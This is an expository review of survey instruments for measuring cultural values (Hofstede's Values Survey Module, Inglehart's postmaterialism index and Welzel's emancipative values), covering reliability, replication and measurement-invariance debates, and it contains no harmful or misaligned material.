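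Schwartz also used several items for each broader value, from two for hedonism to eight for universalism, a concern for all people and for nature. In Rokeach's survey, the score for equality depends on how a person interprets one word and its short explanation, while an unusual interpretation of one item among eight affects the score less. Braithwaite and Law had recommended both multi-item measures and ratings in 1985, and proposed an alternative instrument based on Rokeach's work. Some researchers who kept Rokeach's words also stopped using rankings. De Wet and colleagues had their students rate the values on a six-point scale, partly because ratings suit factor analysis better.

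Ranking also makes a list hard to revise, much as it did in the Study of Values. Suppose a researcher adds health to the terminal values to fill the gap that Braithwaite and Law found, and a respondent ranks it third. The 16 values that were third or lower each drop one place. With ratings, a researcher can add health without changing the other scores. Schwartz made use of this by encouraging collaborators in other countries to add values they thought the survey had missed.

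## Hofstede's Values Survey Module

Geert Hofstede, a Dutch researcher who studied organizations, used questionnaires to describe whole countries rather than individuals' priorities, as Rokeach's survey does. In his 1980 book, *Culture's Consequences*, he scored 40 countries on four dimensions, including individualism. He offered the Values Survey Module (VSM), a set of questions, to researchers who wanted to repeat the comparison or extend it to new countries.

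### Surveys of IBM employees

Hofstede's data came from IBM's surveys of staff at its national subsidiaries between 1967 and 1973. He and his later collaborator Michael Minkov conceded that IBM's questionnaire had "not really been composed for the purpose" of showing national differences in values. *Measuring Cultural Dimensions* (Gerlach and Eriksson, 2021) notes that Hofstede picked the items for each dimension afterwards, from a much longer list.

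Surveying a single company helped Hofstede compare countries. *Replicating and Extending Cross-National Value Studies* (Hofstede, 2013) calls national samples "matched" if they are similar in all measurable respects except nationality. Employees in Brazil and Sweden both worked for IBM, and Hofstede compared people in the same seven occupational categories, so differences in their answers were more likely to reflect their countries. But the same kind of job can put people in different positions in society. *New developments in Hofstede's Individualism-Collectivism* (Komisarof and Akaliyski, 2025) points out that a middle-class person is about average in France but belongs to roughly the top 5% in India.

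Hofstede averaged the answers by country and ran a factor analysis on the averages, which led to the first four dimensions in this table. The other two came later.

| Dimension | What a high score means | First source |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | People with little power expect and accept inequality | IBM surveys |
| Individualism | People look after themselves and their immediate families | IBM surveys |
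| Masculinity | Achievement, assertiveness and material success count for a lot | IBM surveys |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Ambiguous situations make people uncomfortable | IBM surveys |
| Long-term orientation | Thrift and effort now, to prepare for the future | Chinese Value Survey |
| Indulgence | People are free to enjoy life and have fun | World Values Survey |

The items were much narrower than these descriptions. The 1980 individualism scale covered six things a person might want from a job. Personal time, freedom in how to do the work and challenging tasks counted towards individualism, while training, good physical conditions and full use of one's skills counted against it. None of the six items is about loyalty to a group, which is central to Hofstede's definition of collectivism, the opposite pole.

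Still, the six items varied together across countries, with an alpha of 0.77, and the three items for power distance reached 0.84. These figures probably overstate the scales' reliability. If a researcher picks items from a long questionnaire because their averages rise and fall together, those items will have a high alpha in that dataset and usually a lower one in new data.

Some of the later country scores were also based on little data. Hofstede added ten countries with 56 to 132 respondents each, and gave the Arabic-speaking region a single score based on 141 employees from seven countries. Later editions list scores for 76 countries and regions, some taken from other researchers' replications and some from experts' estimates.

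### Long-term orientation and indulgence

Michael Harris Bond, a psychologist in Hong Kong, led a team that built a questionnaire with the help of Chinese academics instead of starting from Western ideas about values. They gave this Chinese Value Survey to students in 23 countries and reported the results in 1987. One of their dimensions, Confucian work dynamism, was not among Hofstede's four. Hofstede adopted it under the name long-term orientation.

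Minkov derived indulgence in 2007 by combining questions about happiness, freedom and leisure from the World Values Survey, a series of nationally representative surveys that began in 1981. He also found a dimension that overlapped so much with long-term orientation that he and Hofstede came to treat the two as equivalent and recalculated the long-term orientation scores from World Values Survey data. Hofstede accepted indulgence as his sixth dimension in 2010, and the scores published then for indulgence and long-term orientation came from the 2005 to 2009 survey wave.

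### Five versions of the questionnaire

Hofstede sent out his first list of questions hesitantly, because he doubted that everyone who asked for it was competent to compare cultures. He and his co-authors then revised it four times.

| Version | What changed |
|---|---|
| VSM 80 | Items from the IBM study, covering the four original dimensions |
| VSM 82 | An improved set of items, based on an analysis of the first results |
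| VSM 94 | Long-term orientation added; four items for every dimension, 20 in all |
| VSM 08 | Seven dimensions, 28 items |
| VSM 2013 | Six dimensions, 24 items |

The VSM has kept its name but little of its original content. Gerlach and Eriksson found that only one of the four power distance items in the 2013 version resembles an item from the IBM study. That item is the statement that organizations should avoid giving certain subordinates two bosses "at all cost".

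Many of the questions are still about work. In Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013), respondents imagine an ideal job and mark how important it would be to "have security of employment" or to "have a job respected by your family and friends". They answer from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of very little or no importance). The individualism score for a country is

individualism = 35(m04 − m01) + 35(m09 − m06) + C

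where m04 is the country's average answer to item 4, and so on, and C is a constant that the researcher chooses. Take two invented countries:

| Item | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| 01: time for personal or home life | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 04: security of employment | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 06: interesting work | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 09: job respected by family and friends | 2.6 | 2.2 |

Country A gets 35(0.3) + 35(0.8) = 38.5, and Country B gets 35(−0.4) + 35(0.1) = −10.5, a difference of 49 points. If the researcher sets C at 40 to keep both scores between 0 and 100, the scores become 78.5 and 29.5, and the difference stays the same.

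The two countries' averages differ by no more than 0.4 on any item, yet their individualism scores differ by 49 points, more than the 45 points Hofstede published between the United States and Japan. The multiplier also makes the score sensitive to wording, so a translation that raises the average answer to item 4 by 0.2 adds 7 points to individualism. The Hofstede website's page for the *VSM 2013* offers translations that users have sent in, "without quality control".

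Hofstede never published the constants used in his own country scores, so Country A's 78.5 can't be compared with the published score for, say, France. *Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026), which gave the questionnaire to an AI model, therefore compared only differences between scores, because the constant cancels out when one score is subtracted from another. The paper notes that the official manual also warns against comparing new scores with the published ones.

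### Spector's test and Hofstede's reply

Spector, Cooper and colleagues (2001), in *An International Study of the Psychometric Properties of the Hofstede Values Survey*, examined the 1994 version in samples from 23 nations and provinces. Among individual respondents, most alphas fell below even a lenient 0.60. Because the VSM is meant for comparing countries, low alphas among individuals are weak evidence against it. *Hofstede’s VSM-94 revisited*, in which Kruger and Roodt tested the same version on 231 managers in one company, has this limitation. Spector and colleagues, however, also averaged the answers within each sample and calculated alpha across the 23 averages. Alpha was still poor for every dimension except long-term orientation, and their factor analysis did not recover the five dimensions.

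Hofstede replied in 2002 that the validity of the country scores was well established, so the scales had to be reliable. Valid scores do have to be reasonably reliable, since scores that were mostly noise could not predict anything. But researchers had established the validity of the scores from the IBM study, and the 1994 version had different items, so its reliability needed separate evidence.

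He also suggested that the samples were poorly matched, which is a better objection. If one country's sample consists of young engineers and another's of older clerks, differences in age and occupation will distort the national averages. Spector and Cooper responded by controlling for the make-up of the samples, and the scales did no better. The failed factor analysis is weaker evidence than the alphas, because 23 averages are very few for sorting 20 items into five groups.

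Hofstede applied the rule about matching strictly. Oliver Fischer and Ahmad Al-Issa gave the 1994 version to 329 students from seven Arab societies at a university in the United Arab Emirates, and were surprised that the scores differed from those of IBM's Arab employees around 1970. Hofstede answered that the two groups weren't comparable, and that only similar scores would have been surprising. This makes the published scores hard to refute, since differences between the samples could explain almost any mismatch in absolute scores. But in the same article he also claimed that new studies usually reproduce the differences between countries, which other researchers could test.

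### The 2013 version in 57 countries

Gerlach and Eriksson tested that claim for three of the six dimensions: individualism, power distance and indulgence. They used a survey from 2019 and 2020 that included the 2013 version's four items for each dimension. It had 22,863 respondents in 57 countries, and 79% of them were students. They calculated alpha across the country averages and correlated the new country scores with the published ones. The missing constants do not affect the correlations because they would add the same number to every country's score.

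| | Individualism | Power distance | Indulgence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, all respondents | 0.04 | −0.71 | 0.31 |
| Mean correlation between items implied by that alpha | 0.01 | −0.12 | 0.10 |
| Alpha, female students aged 18 to 28 | 0.13 | −0.34 | 0.37 |
| Correlation with published country scores | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.28 |

The second row shows the mean correlation between items, calculated from alpha and the number of items *k* as *r* = α / (*k* − (*k* − 1)α). For power distance, which has four items, that is −0.71 / (4 + 2.13), or −0.12. On average, countries that scored higher for power distance on one item scored slightly lower on the others. An alpha of 0.70 would have required a mean correlation of 0.37. The third row is Gerlach and Eriksson's answer to the objection about matching. It covers 8,620 young women, who were much more alike than the full sample, but the alphas improved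 only a little.

The scoring may explain part of this. All four individualism items are ratings of importance, and the scoring reverses two of them. If people in some countries mark everything as important, those countries will score high on the two reversed items and low on the others. This lowers alpha, even though the habit cancels out of the total score.

The correlations with the published scores don't have that problem, but they are also poor. Gerlach and Eriksson wanted correlations of at least 0.60, and even the upper ends of the 95% intervals are below that, at 0.52 for individualism, 0.39 for power distance and 0.51 for indulgence.

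One possible explanation is that the samples did not represent their countries, since they consisted mostly of students in cities. To check this, Gerlach and Eriksson compared the samples' answers to a different set of questions, about autonomy, with those of representative samples in the World Values Survey. Across 46 countries, the two sets of national averages correlated at 0.65, about as high as retest correlations for early versions of the VSM. So the samples did reflect national differences in at least one value. The check is less convincing for questions about work, because many of the students had probably never had a boss.

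Countries may also have changed since the IBM surveys, but that cannot be the whole explanation. The published indulgence scores come mainly from data collected after 2005, and the correlation for indulgence was still only 0.28.

Gerlach and Eriksson blame the questionnaire. On the power distance scale, the one item that resembles an original, about having two bosses, correlated at 0.54 with the published scores, far better than the other three. On the indulgence scale, the happiness item did best, at 0.40, and it is close to the World Values Survey question behind the published scores. Individualism doesn't fit this pattern. The item about time for personal or home life is close to one of the six in the 1980 scale, but it correlated at −0.20 with the published scores, the wrong direction. Restoring the old items might therefore not be enough to repair the scale.

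### Other replications

Vas Taras, Piers Steel and Bradley Kirkman reached a more favourable result in a 2012 meta-analysis of studies that measured Hofstede's dimensions. The newer country scores matched the 1980 ones fairly closely, though the match weakened over time. Hofstede had argued that if cultures change, they move in parallel and keep their relative positions. The weakening match counts against this, unless changes in the questionnaires caused it.

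Many of the studies in the meta-analysis had not used the VSM, so the 1980 scores could describe real differences between countries even if the 2013 version measures them badly. But Gerlach and Eriksson also compared their results with Taras's scores for the 2000s, and found correlations of 0.41 for individualism and 0.14 for power distance. They add, at a reviewer's suggestion, that journals may have been less willing to publish replications whose results differed from Hofstede's, which would make the meta-analysis too favourable.

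The evidence for masculinity and uncertainty avoidance is worse. Minkov and Anneli Kaasa followed Hofstede's own approach in 47 countries and could not replicate either dimension. By then Minkov had already proposed a different model in *A revision of Hofstede's model of national culture* (2017), where he wrote that the original "rests partly on faith" and had never been fully replicated. His version drops masculinity, uncertainty avoidance and indulgence, merges power distance into individualism because countries' scores on the two are so closely related, and keeps long-term orientation in a reworked form.

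### Two sets of published scores

For the new model, *A revision of Hofstede's individualism-collectivism dimension* (Minkov, Dutt and colleagues, 2017) used a 2015 survey of 52,974 people, chosen to represent the populations of 56 countries. Respondents chose between opposite statements, such as "I hate to be a boss" and "I like to tell people what to do", or placed themselves in between. In 2022 Minkov and Kaasa added 47 countries by using three World Values Survey questions on whether homosexuality, abortion and divorce can be justified.

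These scores then replaced part of the old set. The Culture Factor, a consulting firm, runs the widely used country comparison website that was called Hofstede Insights until 2023. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, the firm changed its scores for individualism and long-term orientation on 16 October 2023. The Hofstede website, which Hofstede's son Gert Jan maintains, kept the earlier scores.

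| Dimension | Hofstede website | The Culture Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism | IBM surveys and later additions | Minkov and Kaasa's scores |
| Long-term orientation | World Values Survey, 2005 to 2009 | Minkov and Kaasa's scores |
| Power distance, uncertainty avoidance | IBM surveys and later additions | Same as the Hofstede website |
| Masculinity | IBM surveys and later additions | Same scores, renamed Motivation towards Achievement and Success |
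| Indulgence | World Values Survey, 2005 to 2009 | Same as the Hofstede website |

In the best-known change, the individualism score of the United States fell from 91 to 60, while Japan's rose from 46 to 62. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (2024) lists the old scores. The Culture Factor suggests that rising inequality may have made the United States less individualist, and that IBM's mostly white American sample may have inflated the old score. But the questions had also changed. In the 2015 survey, for instance, strictly following religious rules counts towards collectivism, which lowers the individualism score of a country as religious as the United States.

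Gert Jan Hofstede objects in *Launching new Hofstede culture comparison tool* that the new individualism is a different concept and should have a different name. He also thinks few observers would call Japan more individualist than the United States. He is right about the name. The old and new scores correlate at 0.75 across 58 countries, which is high, but some countries still moved a long way.

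His appeal to observers' impressions is weaker, because Hofstede's own books helped form them. Other measures mostly agree with the new scores. The online supplementary materials to *Individualism–Collectivism* (Akaliyski, Vignoles and colleagues, 2025) compare Hofstede's scores with four later measures of individualism or closely related dimensions in 37 countries. The later measures correlate with one another at 0.81 to 0.92, but with Hofstede's scores at only 0.70 to 0.79. Akaliyski and colleagues conclude that Hofstede's scores greatly overstate individualism in English-speaking countries and collectivism in East Asia. Minkov is a co-author, but two of the four later measures come from other research groups, Schwartz's and the GLOBE study of managers.

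The new scores also have problems. Punctuality counts as individualist, though Minkov and his co-authors admitted that this item was not strongly convincing. The two data sources also give different countries as the most individualist, the Netherlands in the 2015 survey and Sweden in the World Values Survey. Akaliyski and colleagues have since built another index covering 102 countries and territories, entirely from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart.

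Almost none of the scores on either website come from the VSM 2013, the questionnaire that researchers can download today. No one has produced a full set of country scores with it, though there have been smaller studies, such as one of several Arab states. The power distance scores that people cite usually come from answers that IBM employees gave around 1970, mostly to questions that the 2013 version no longer contains. Gerlach and Eriksson advise researchers to use other instruments for individualism and power distance, and to go back to the World Values Survey for indulgence.

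## Inglehart's postmaterialism index and its successors

Ronald Inglehart, an American political scientist, founded the World Values Survey, which supplied many of the newer country scores in the dispute over Hofstede's dimensions. His own measure of values is older and much shorter than that survey. In 1970 he used surveys that asked people in six West European countries to choose between four national goals. He argued from the answers that prosperity was changing what Europeans wanted from politics.

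### The thesis

Inglehart combined two hypotheses. The scarcity hypothesis is that people prioritize whatever is in short supply, so those who lack money or safety care most about prices and order. The socialization hypothesis is that these priorities form mostly in youth and then last. Europeans who grew up during depression and war should therefore keep putting security first even after they become comfortable, while those who grew up in the postwar boom should care more about free speech and a say in decisions. Inglehart first called the two outlooks acquisitive and post-bourgeois, and later materialist and postmaterialist.

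If he was right, each country should move slowly towards postmaterialism as older generations die, with setbacks when inflation makes people of all ages feel less secure. The age gap in 1970 was not enough to show this, because young people had also had more schooling and might become more materialist as they aged. Researchers needed to follow the same generations over time, which they could do once the Eurobarometer, the European Community's twice-yearly opinion poll, began to include the four goals regularly in the mid-1970s.

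### Four goals

Respondents choose the most important goal for their country over the next ten or fifteen years, and then the second most important.

| Goal | Type |
|---|---|
| Maintaining order in the nation | Materialist |
| Giving the people more say in important government decisions | Postmaterialist |
| Fighting rising prices | Materialist |
| Protecting freedom of speech | Postmaterialist |

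People who choose both materialist goals, in either order, count as materialists, and people who choose both postmaterialist goals count as postmaterialists. Everyone else counts as mixed. Researchers usually summarize a country by subtracting the percentage of materialists from the percentage of postmaterialists. This balance score can mislead, as Clarke, Kornberg and colleagues (1999) point out in *The Effect of Economic Priorities on the Measurement of Value Change*. If materialists fall from 20% to 10% and postmaterialists from 30% to 25%, the balance rises from +10 to +15 even though the share of postmaterialists has fallen.

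The answers are ipsative, like Rokeach's rankings. Someone who chooses prices first has only one materialist goal left but two postmaterialist ones. If people chose two of the four goals at random, two thirds would be mixed and a sixth would fall into each of the other two groups.

Darren Davis and Christian Davenport argued in 1999 that the index was invalid because people's first and second choices went together no more often than chance would predict. Inglehart and Abramson (1999), in *Measuring Postmaterialism*, replied that the critics made unwarranted assumptions about how ipsative answers should be related, and that the index predicted people's views on other issues. The German data that Clarke and colleagues published partly support Inglehart. If western Germans in 1996 had picked their second goal in proportion to its popularity as a first choice, about 22% would have been materialists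 and 10% postmaterialists. The actual figures were 30% and 16%, so the choices did go together, though not strongly.

### Jobs instead of prices

In the early 1980s inflation fell sharply in Western Europe and unemployment rose. The index's four goals did not include jobs, and only people who chose fighting rising prices could count as materialists. Harold Clarke and other critics therefore suspected that much of the apparent shift in values came from the questionnaire, because people who stopped worrying about prices had to choose another goal.

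Clarke and other co-authors had already found that rising unemployment in eight countries between 1976 and 1992 was associated with a larger share of postmaterialists, contrary to the scarcity hypothesis. Paul Abramson, Susan Ellis and Inglehart replied in 1997 that this relationship disappeared once they added a steady trend over time to the analysis. They took the trend to represent generational replacement, as people raised in hard times died and people raised in prosperity reached adulthood. Their critics answered that the same trend could reflect the fall in inflation and the rise in unemployment. More national averages were unlikely to settle the dispute, because generational replacement, inflation and unemployment had all changed together.

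Clarke and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in February 1996, sending a postal questionnaire to Canadians who had taken part in national telephone surveys around the 1995 Quebec referendum. A random half received the four standard goals, and the other half received the same list with "creating more jobs" in place of "fighting rising prices". About 700 people answered each version, a response rate of 65%. Canadian inflation was only 1.6% that year, while unemployment was 9.7%. Respondents' average concern was 88 out of 100 for unemployment and 74 for inflation.

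Surveys in Germany repeated the experiment in 1996 with face-to-face interviews and a goal about fighting unemployment. All figures in the table except the balance scores are percentages.

| | Canada: prices | Canada: jobs | Western Germany: prices | Western Germany: jobs | Eastern Germany: prices | Eastern Germany: jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the economic goal first | 15 | 52 | 18 | 40 | 19 | 51 |
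| Materialist | 25 | 38 | 30 | 42 | 35 | 53 |
| Postmaterialist | 17 | 11 | 16 | 7 | 11 | 2 |
| Balance score | −8 | −27 | −14 | −35 | −24 | −51 |

In Canada, the change was concentrated among people who were more concerned about unemployment than inflation. In this group, 19% were materialists on the standard version, which left out unemployment, and 44% were materialists on the jobs version.

In 1997 German interviewers also gave both versions to the same people about 15 minutes apart, so respondents' values are unlikely to have changed in between. On average, 34% of respondents changed category. Among western Germans who answered the standard version first and scored as postmaterialist, 69% scored as mixed or materialist on the second version.

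The experiments leave little doubt that the share of materialists depends on which economic problem the questionnaire mentions. They are weaker evidence for Clarke and colleagues' conclusion that the long-term trend was an artefact, because nobody knows how Europeans would have answered the jobs version during the inflation of the 1970s. Jobs might have been the more popular goal then too. Even among Canadians who worried more about inflation than unemployment, 40% were materialists on the jobs version and 28% on the standard one. But these groups had only 83 and 74 members, and the pattern reversed among those equally worried about both.

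Clarke and colleagues also found a large age gap in the German data from 1997. After allowing for wording, economic worries, education and income, they estimated that the odds of being a postmaterialist rather than a materialist were about 15 times as high for Germans aged 18 to 25 as for those over 65. Inglehart's thesis predicts this pattern, although a single survey can't separate the effects of generation from those of life stage. The Canadian data show no clear age difference, which counts against the thesis.

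Inglehart and Abramson accepted that economic conditions, particularly inflation, affect the answers. *Measuring Postmaterialism* reported that a substantial shift remained after controlling for inflation, and that rising unemployment had partly offset the effect of falling inflation. This answers the claim that the trend is entirely an artefact, but it does not make any single year's balance score a good measure of how materialist a country is.

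Inflation returned in many rich countries after 2021. Both sides expect the share of materialists to rise with prices, so such a rise would not show who was right. Repeating the Canadian experiment would be more informative. If Clarke and colleagues were right about why the versions differed, the gap between the versions should narrow or reverse when people worry more about prices than jobs.

### Twelve goals

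By 1973 Inglehart had added two more sets of four goals. Respondents again choose two from each set.

| Set | Materialist goals | Postmaterialist goals |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Order; fighting rising prices | More say in government; freedom of speech |
| First addition | Economic growth; strong defence | More say at work and in communities; more beautiful cities and countryside |
| Second addition | A stable economy; fighting crime | A less impersonal society; a society where ideas count more than money |

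The usual score counts how many of the postmaterialist goals a person chooses, leaving out the goal about beautiful cities, which did not fit well with the others. Only one of the twelve goals is now about prices, so a change in inflation should affect the total less. Four of the added goals are materialist, which gives people who aren't worried about prices other materialist goals to choose, but there is still none about unemployment.

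Rabušic (2000), in *Is Czech Society ‘Post-materialist’?*, found that the longer list did not work in Czechoslovak data from 1990 and 1991, and went back to the four original goals to describe the following decade. The Japanese translation changed the "less impersonal" society to one with "more harmonious human relations", which a traditional respondent could readily choose. Inglehart conceded that some of the new goals did not work in Japan, but maintained that the original four did.

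Scott Flanagan, a political scientist who studied Japan, argued that the index mixes economic priorities with a separate division between authoritarian and libertarian values. Someone may want order without caring much about money, or want both free speech and lower prices. Flanagan also noted that the share of materialists in Japan fell from 38% in 1976 to 14% in 1980. Generational replacement could not have caused such a large change in four years.

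Davis, Dowley and Silver, in *Postmaterialism in world societies* (1999), questioned whether the twelve goals measure a single value. They checked whether people's answers agreed across the three sets of goals, as they should if one underlying priority guides them all. Adding goals makes an index less dependent on any one item, but the index still won't measure a single value if people choose order, growth and defence for different reasons.

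### The two-dimensional map

The World Values Survey allowed Inglehart to look beyond national goals, because its questionnaire also covers religion, gender roles, work, democracy and tolerance. The project's brochure *Values Change the World* reports that it surveyed 97 societies in five waves between 1981 and 2007.

In the 1990s Inglehart used factor analysis on country averages and found two broad dimensions. In 2000 he and Wayne Baker published the standard version of the resulting map, which uses five indicators for each dimension.

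| Dimension | Indicators of a high score |
|---|---|
| Traditional to secular-rational | God is not very important; children should learn independence and determination more than obedience and faith; abortion can be justifiable; weaker national pride; less desire for respect for authority |
| Survival to self-expression | Postmaterialist choices among the four goals; happiness; homosexuality can be justifiable; signing petitions; trust in other people |

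Inglehart associated the first dimension mainly with industrialization and the second with the move to a service economy. A single scale from materialist to postmaterialist would not distinguish a religious, fairly tolerant country from a secular country where people are poor and distrustful, but the two appear in different places on the map.

The four goals thus became one indicator of a much broader construct. *World Value Survey Data*, a note on choosing survey questions for a computer model, says that each dimension is related to many variables, so the ten indicators could have been chosen differently. The map also describes countries rather than individuals. Happiness, trust and tolerance tend to be high in the same countries, but a happy person is not necessarily more tolerant than an unhappy one in the same country.

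### Emancipative values

Christian Welzel, a German political scientist who worked with Inglehart, published a revised index in 2013. He defined emancipative values as an emphasis on freedom of choice and equality of opportunity, and measured them with twelve items in four groups.

| Component | Items |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Children should learn independence and imagination, and obedience is not a priority |
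| Equality | Women and men should have equal claims to jobs, university education and political leadership |
| Choice | Divorce, abortion and homosexuality can be justifiable |
| Voice | Priority for free speech, more say in government, and more say at work and in communities |

Welzel started from a definition and then chose items to fit it, whereas the map's dimensions came from correlations between countries. He dropped happiness, trust and petitions. They may accompany self-expression, but happiness is not a value, and signing a petition is a behaviour. The items on abortion and homosexuality, which were on different dimensions of the map, now count towards the same component. The postmaterialist goals remain in the voice component, but choosing order or prices as a goal affects the score only by using up a choice that could have gone to a voice goal.

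The seventh wave of the World Values Survey, conducted between 2017 and 2022, kept the twelve goals and the questions needed for both the map and Welzel's index. The question about men's right to scarce jobs, which is part of the equality component, now offers five answers instead of three. Most of the interviews took place before inflation rose, so this wave is of little use for testing how people's answers about the goals change when prices become a major worry again.

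### Tests across time and countries

Ippel, Gelissen and Moors (2014), in *Investigating longitudinal and cross cultural measurement Invariance of Inglehart’s short post-materialism scale*, used a method suited to rankings to test whether the four goals measured values in the same way across ten West European samples between 1976 and 1997. Scores were comparable over time within every country except Denmark, but not between countries, because people in different countries attached slightly different meanings to the goals. Ippel and colleagues suggest that the goals may measure more than one thing, as Flanagan had argued.

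The result over time helps Inglehart's case, because his thesis is about change within countries. It also fits poorly with Clarke's explanation, because if the prices goal had lost its appeal for reasons unrelated to people's values, its relationship to the rest of the scale should have shifted as inflation fell.

The broader indices did worse. José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested Welzel's values in 2016 and could not get a model of all 98 countries to converge, meaning the software found no stable solution. They reported results for four groups of countries and concluded that the scores were not comparable. In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, Rudnev (2016) describes a similar failed attempt with Hermann Dülmer.

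*The Index of Emancipative Values* (Sokolov, 2018) extended the test to all ten of Welzel's cultural zones, such as Latin America and the Islamic East. The full twelve-item model did not fit well in any of them. Sokolov had to drop the free speech item in five zones and the item about men's right to jobs in three to get a solution at all. The index therefore failed even configural invariance, the least strict condition.

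The ranking format could explain some of this, since ordinary factor analysis does not suit the items for autonomy and voice. But the equality items, which use ordinary answer scales, failed too.

Only choice, which covers acceptance of homosexuality, abortion and divorce, held up, and only under a newer method that tolerates small differences between zones. It failed the exact tests, with the comparative fit index falling from 1.00 to 0.56 as Sokolov required equal loadings and then equal intercepts. At the country level, the newer method worked in most waves. In the others, the countries that fitted worst were all Muslim-majority, including Pakistan, Jordan and Algeria. Acceptance of homosexuality was less closely connected there with acceptance of abortion and divorce. Sokolov suggests that Islamic law may explain this, because it treats homosexual acts as crimes but permits abortion and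 divorce in some circumstances. If so, the test failed because people in these countries think about sexual freedom differently, not because the questions were badly translated.

### Does a failed test matter?

Welzel and Inglehart (2015), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, responded to Alemán and Woods by rejecting their standard. They argued that researchers should judge an index by how it relates to outside facts, such as how democratic a country is. Using emancipative values as an example, they showed that an index can correlate strongly with other variables across countries even when its items don't correlate with each other across individuals.

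This stems from a disagreement about whether the index is a reflective or a formative measure. In a reflective measure, an underlying value causes the answers, so the items should correlate. In a formative measure, the items define the construct, so they need not correlate. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, gives the example of alcohol consumption. A researcher can add up someone's beer, wine and spirits even if people who drink more beer don't drink more wine. Welzel regards emancipative values as formative. If so, weak correlations between voice and choice are not a defect.

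Rudnev was not persuaded, and published Welzel's reply in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016). Welzel argued that demanding internal coherence leads researchers to reject measures that have strong and meaningful links to other variables. Sokolov objected that the index combines different values, each with its own relationship to democracy. If acceptance of divorce and a preference for free speech have different effects, a total score can predict democracy well without showing which one matters. Sokolov later accepted, in *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy*, that some other indices are formative and that invariance tests do not suit them.

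In 2021 Welzel, Lennart Brunkert, Stefan Kruse and Inglehart added a mathematical argument. The European Values Study's *Measurement Equivalence?*, a summary of a talk by Welzel, explains that correlations have less room to vary when a country's average is near the end of an answer scale. Suppose that 2% of people in one country accept homosexuality and 10% accept divorce, and that everyone who accepts homosexuality also accepts divorce. The correlation is only 0.43. If the figures in another country are 50% and 58%, with the same overlap, the correlation is 0.85. An ordinary factor analysis would find a stronger connection in the second country, although the answers in both are as closely connected as their averages allow.

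In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022), Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues answered that factor analysis for ordered categories deals with this problem. These methods treat each answer as a cut-off on a continuous underlying attitude and estimate how the attitudes correlate. Sokolov's tests of emancipative values had already used such a method, and the index still failed. The arithmetic is correct, but it can't explain that failure.

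Meuleman and colleagues also thought that Welzel's group had given too little theoretical reason for calling the index formative. Their most serious objection was that checking an index against outside facts assumes that its scores are comparable. Suppose people in democracies feel freer to tell an interviewer that homosexuality is acceptable. Average scores would then rise with democracy even if private opinions were the same everywhere, and the bias would look like evidence of validity. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, made a similar point, though they agreed that researchers should not rely narrowly on one statistical test.

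In *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) argued that a failed invariance test is inconclusive when countries' averages differ widely, and that failing it does not make the emancipative values index worse at explaining and predicting. They also argued that individual errors mostly cancel out in a national average. This is true of random errors, but a translation that makes everyone in a country sound slightly more tolerant raises the national average by just as much.

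*The Mismeasure of Culture* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) broadened the case against routine testing by arguing that invariance is rarely appropriate for comparing cultures. Psychologists developed the tests partly to make the selection of students and employees fair, which means removing irrelevant group differences, whereas a researcher who studies culture wants to explain those differences. If nearly everyone in a country considers its political system unfair, a factor model has little variation within the country to analyze, but the agreement is itself an important finding.

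Kusano and colleagues tested this with a scale of how fair people think their society is, using samples from 30 countries. The countries' raw averages correlated at 0.60 with the quality of government, although the scale had failed invariance tests. Statistically adjusting for the failures shrank the standard deviation between countries from 0.70 to 0.14 and weakened the correlations with two of the three outside measures. This is good evidence that the adjustment can remove real differences. It is weaker evidence that the raw scores are accurate, because outside measures can't reveal every bias.

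*The mismeasure of comparability*, a commentary on the article, reported a simulation of such biases. Unequal intercepts generally made correlations between countries weaker and less stable, but they inflated a correlation when the bias ran in the same direction as the construct and suppressed it when the bias ran the other way. A strong correlation with good government could therefore come from a sound scale or a biased one. The commentary still agrees that failing an invariance test should not automatically rule out a comparison.

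How much the failures matter depends on the scale. Bratt compared simple averages with adjusted scores for social and political trust in the European Social Survey, using 546,954 respondents from 39 countries. The two sets of country scores were nearly identical, although the simple averages could make the results look more precise than they were. Sokolov's comparison for choice was slightly less favourable. Simple and adjusted country averages correlated at between 0.91 and 0.94 in three waves of the World Values Survey, but at only 0.82 in the fourth wave. Neither result can be extended to emancipative values as a whole, because adjusted scores require a model that fits the data, and Sokolov could not find one for the full index.

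## Schwartz's value surveys

Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, wanted to supply a theory of how values relate to one another, which Rokeach's survey lacked. *Operationalizing the Theory of Human Values* (Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz, 2013) recounts that he and Wolfgang Bilsky began with data from Rokeach's questionnaire. They ignored its division into two lists, grouped the values by the goals they express, and found seven groups arranged in a circle. Schwartz published the full theory in 1992, with ten values and a new questionnaire to test it.

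### Ten values and where they come from

Schwartz defines values as goals that guide people's lives, so he distinguishes them by the kind of goal. He argues that people everywhere have to meet three requirements: their biological needs, coordination with other people, and the survival of their groups. They turn these requirements into goals they can talk about. Conformity, for example, comes from the last two, because people can't cooperate or hold a group together unless they restrain impulses that would hurt others.

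| Value | Goal | Requirements behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Organism, coordination |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Organism |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Organism |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Coordination, group |
| Power | Status and control over people and resources | Coordination, group |
| Security | Safety and stability of self and society | All three |
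| Conformity | Restraint of actions that upset others or break rules | Coordination, group |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and ideas | Group |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people one is close to | All three |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Organism, group |

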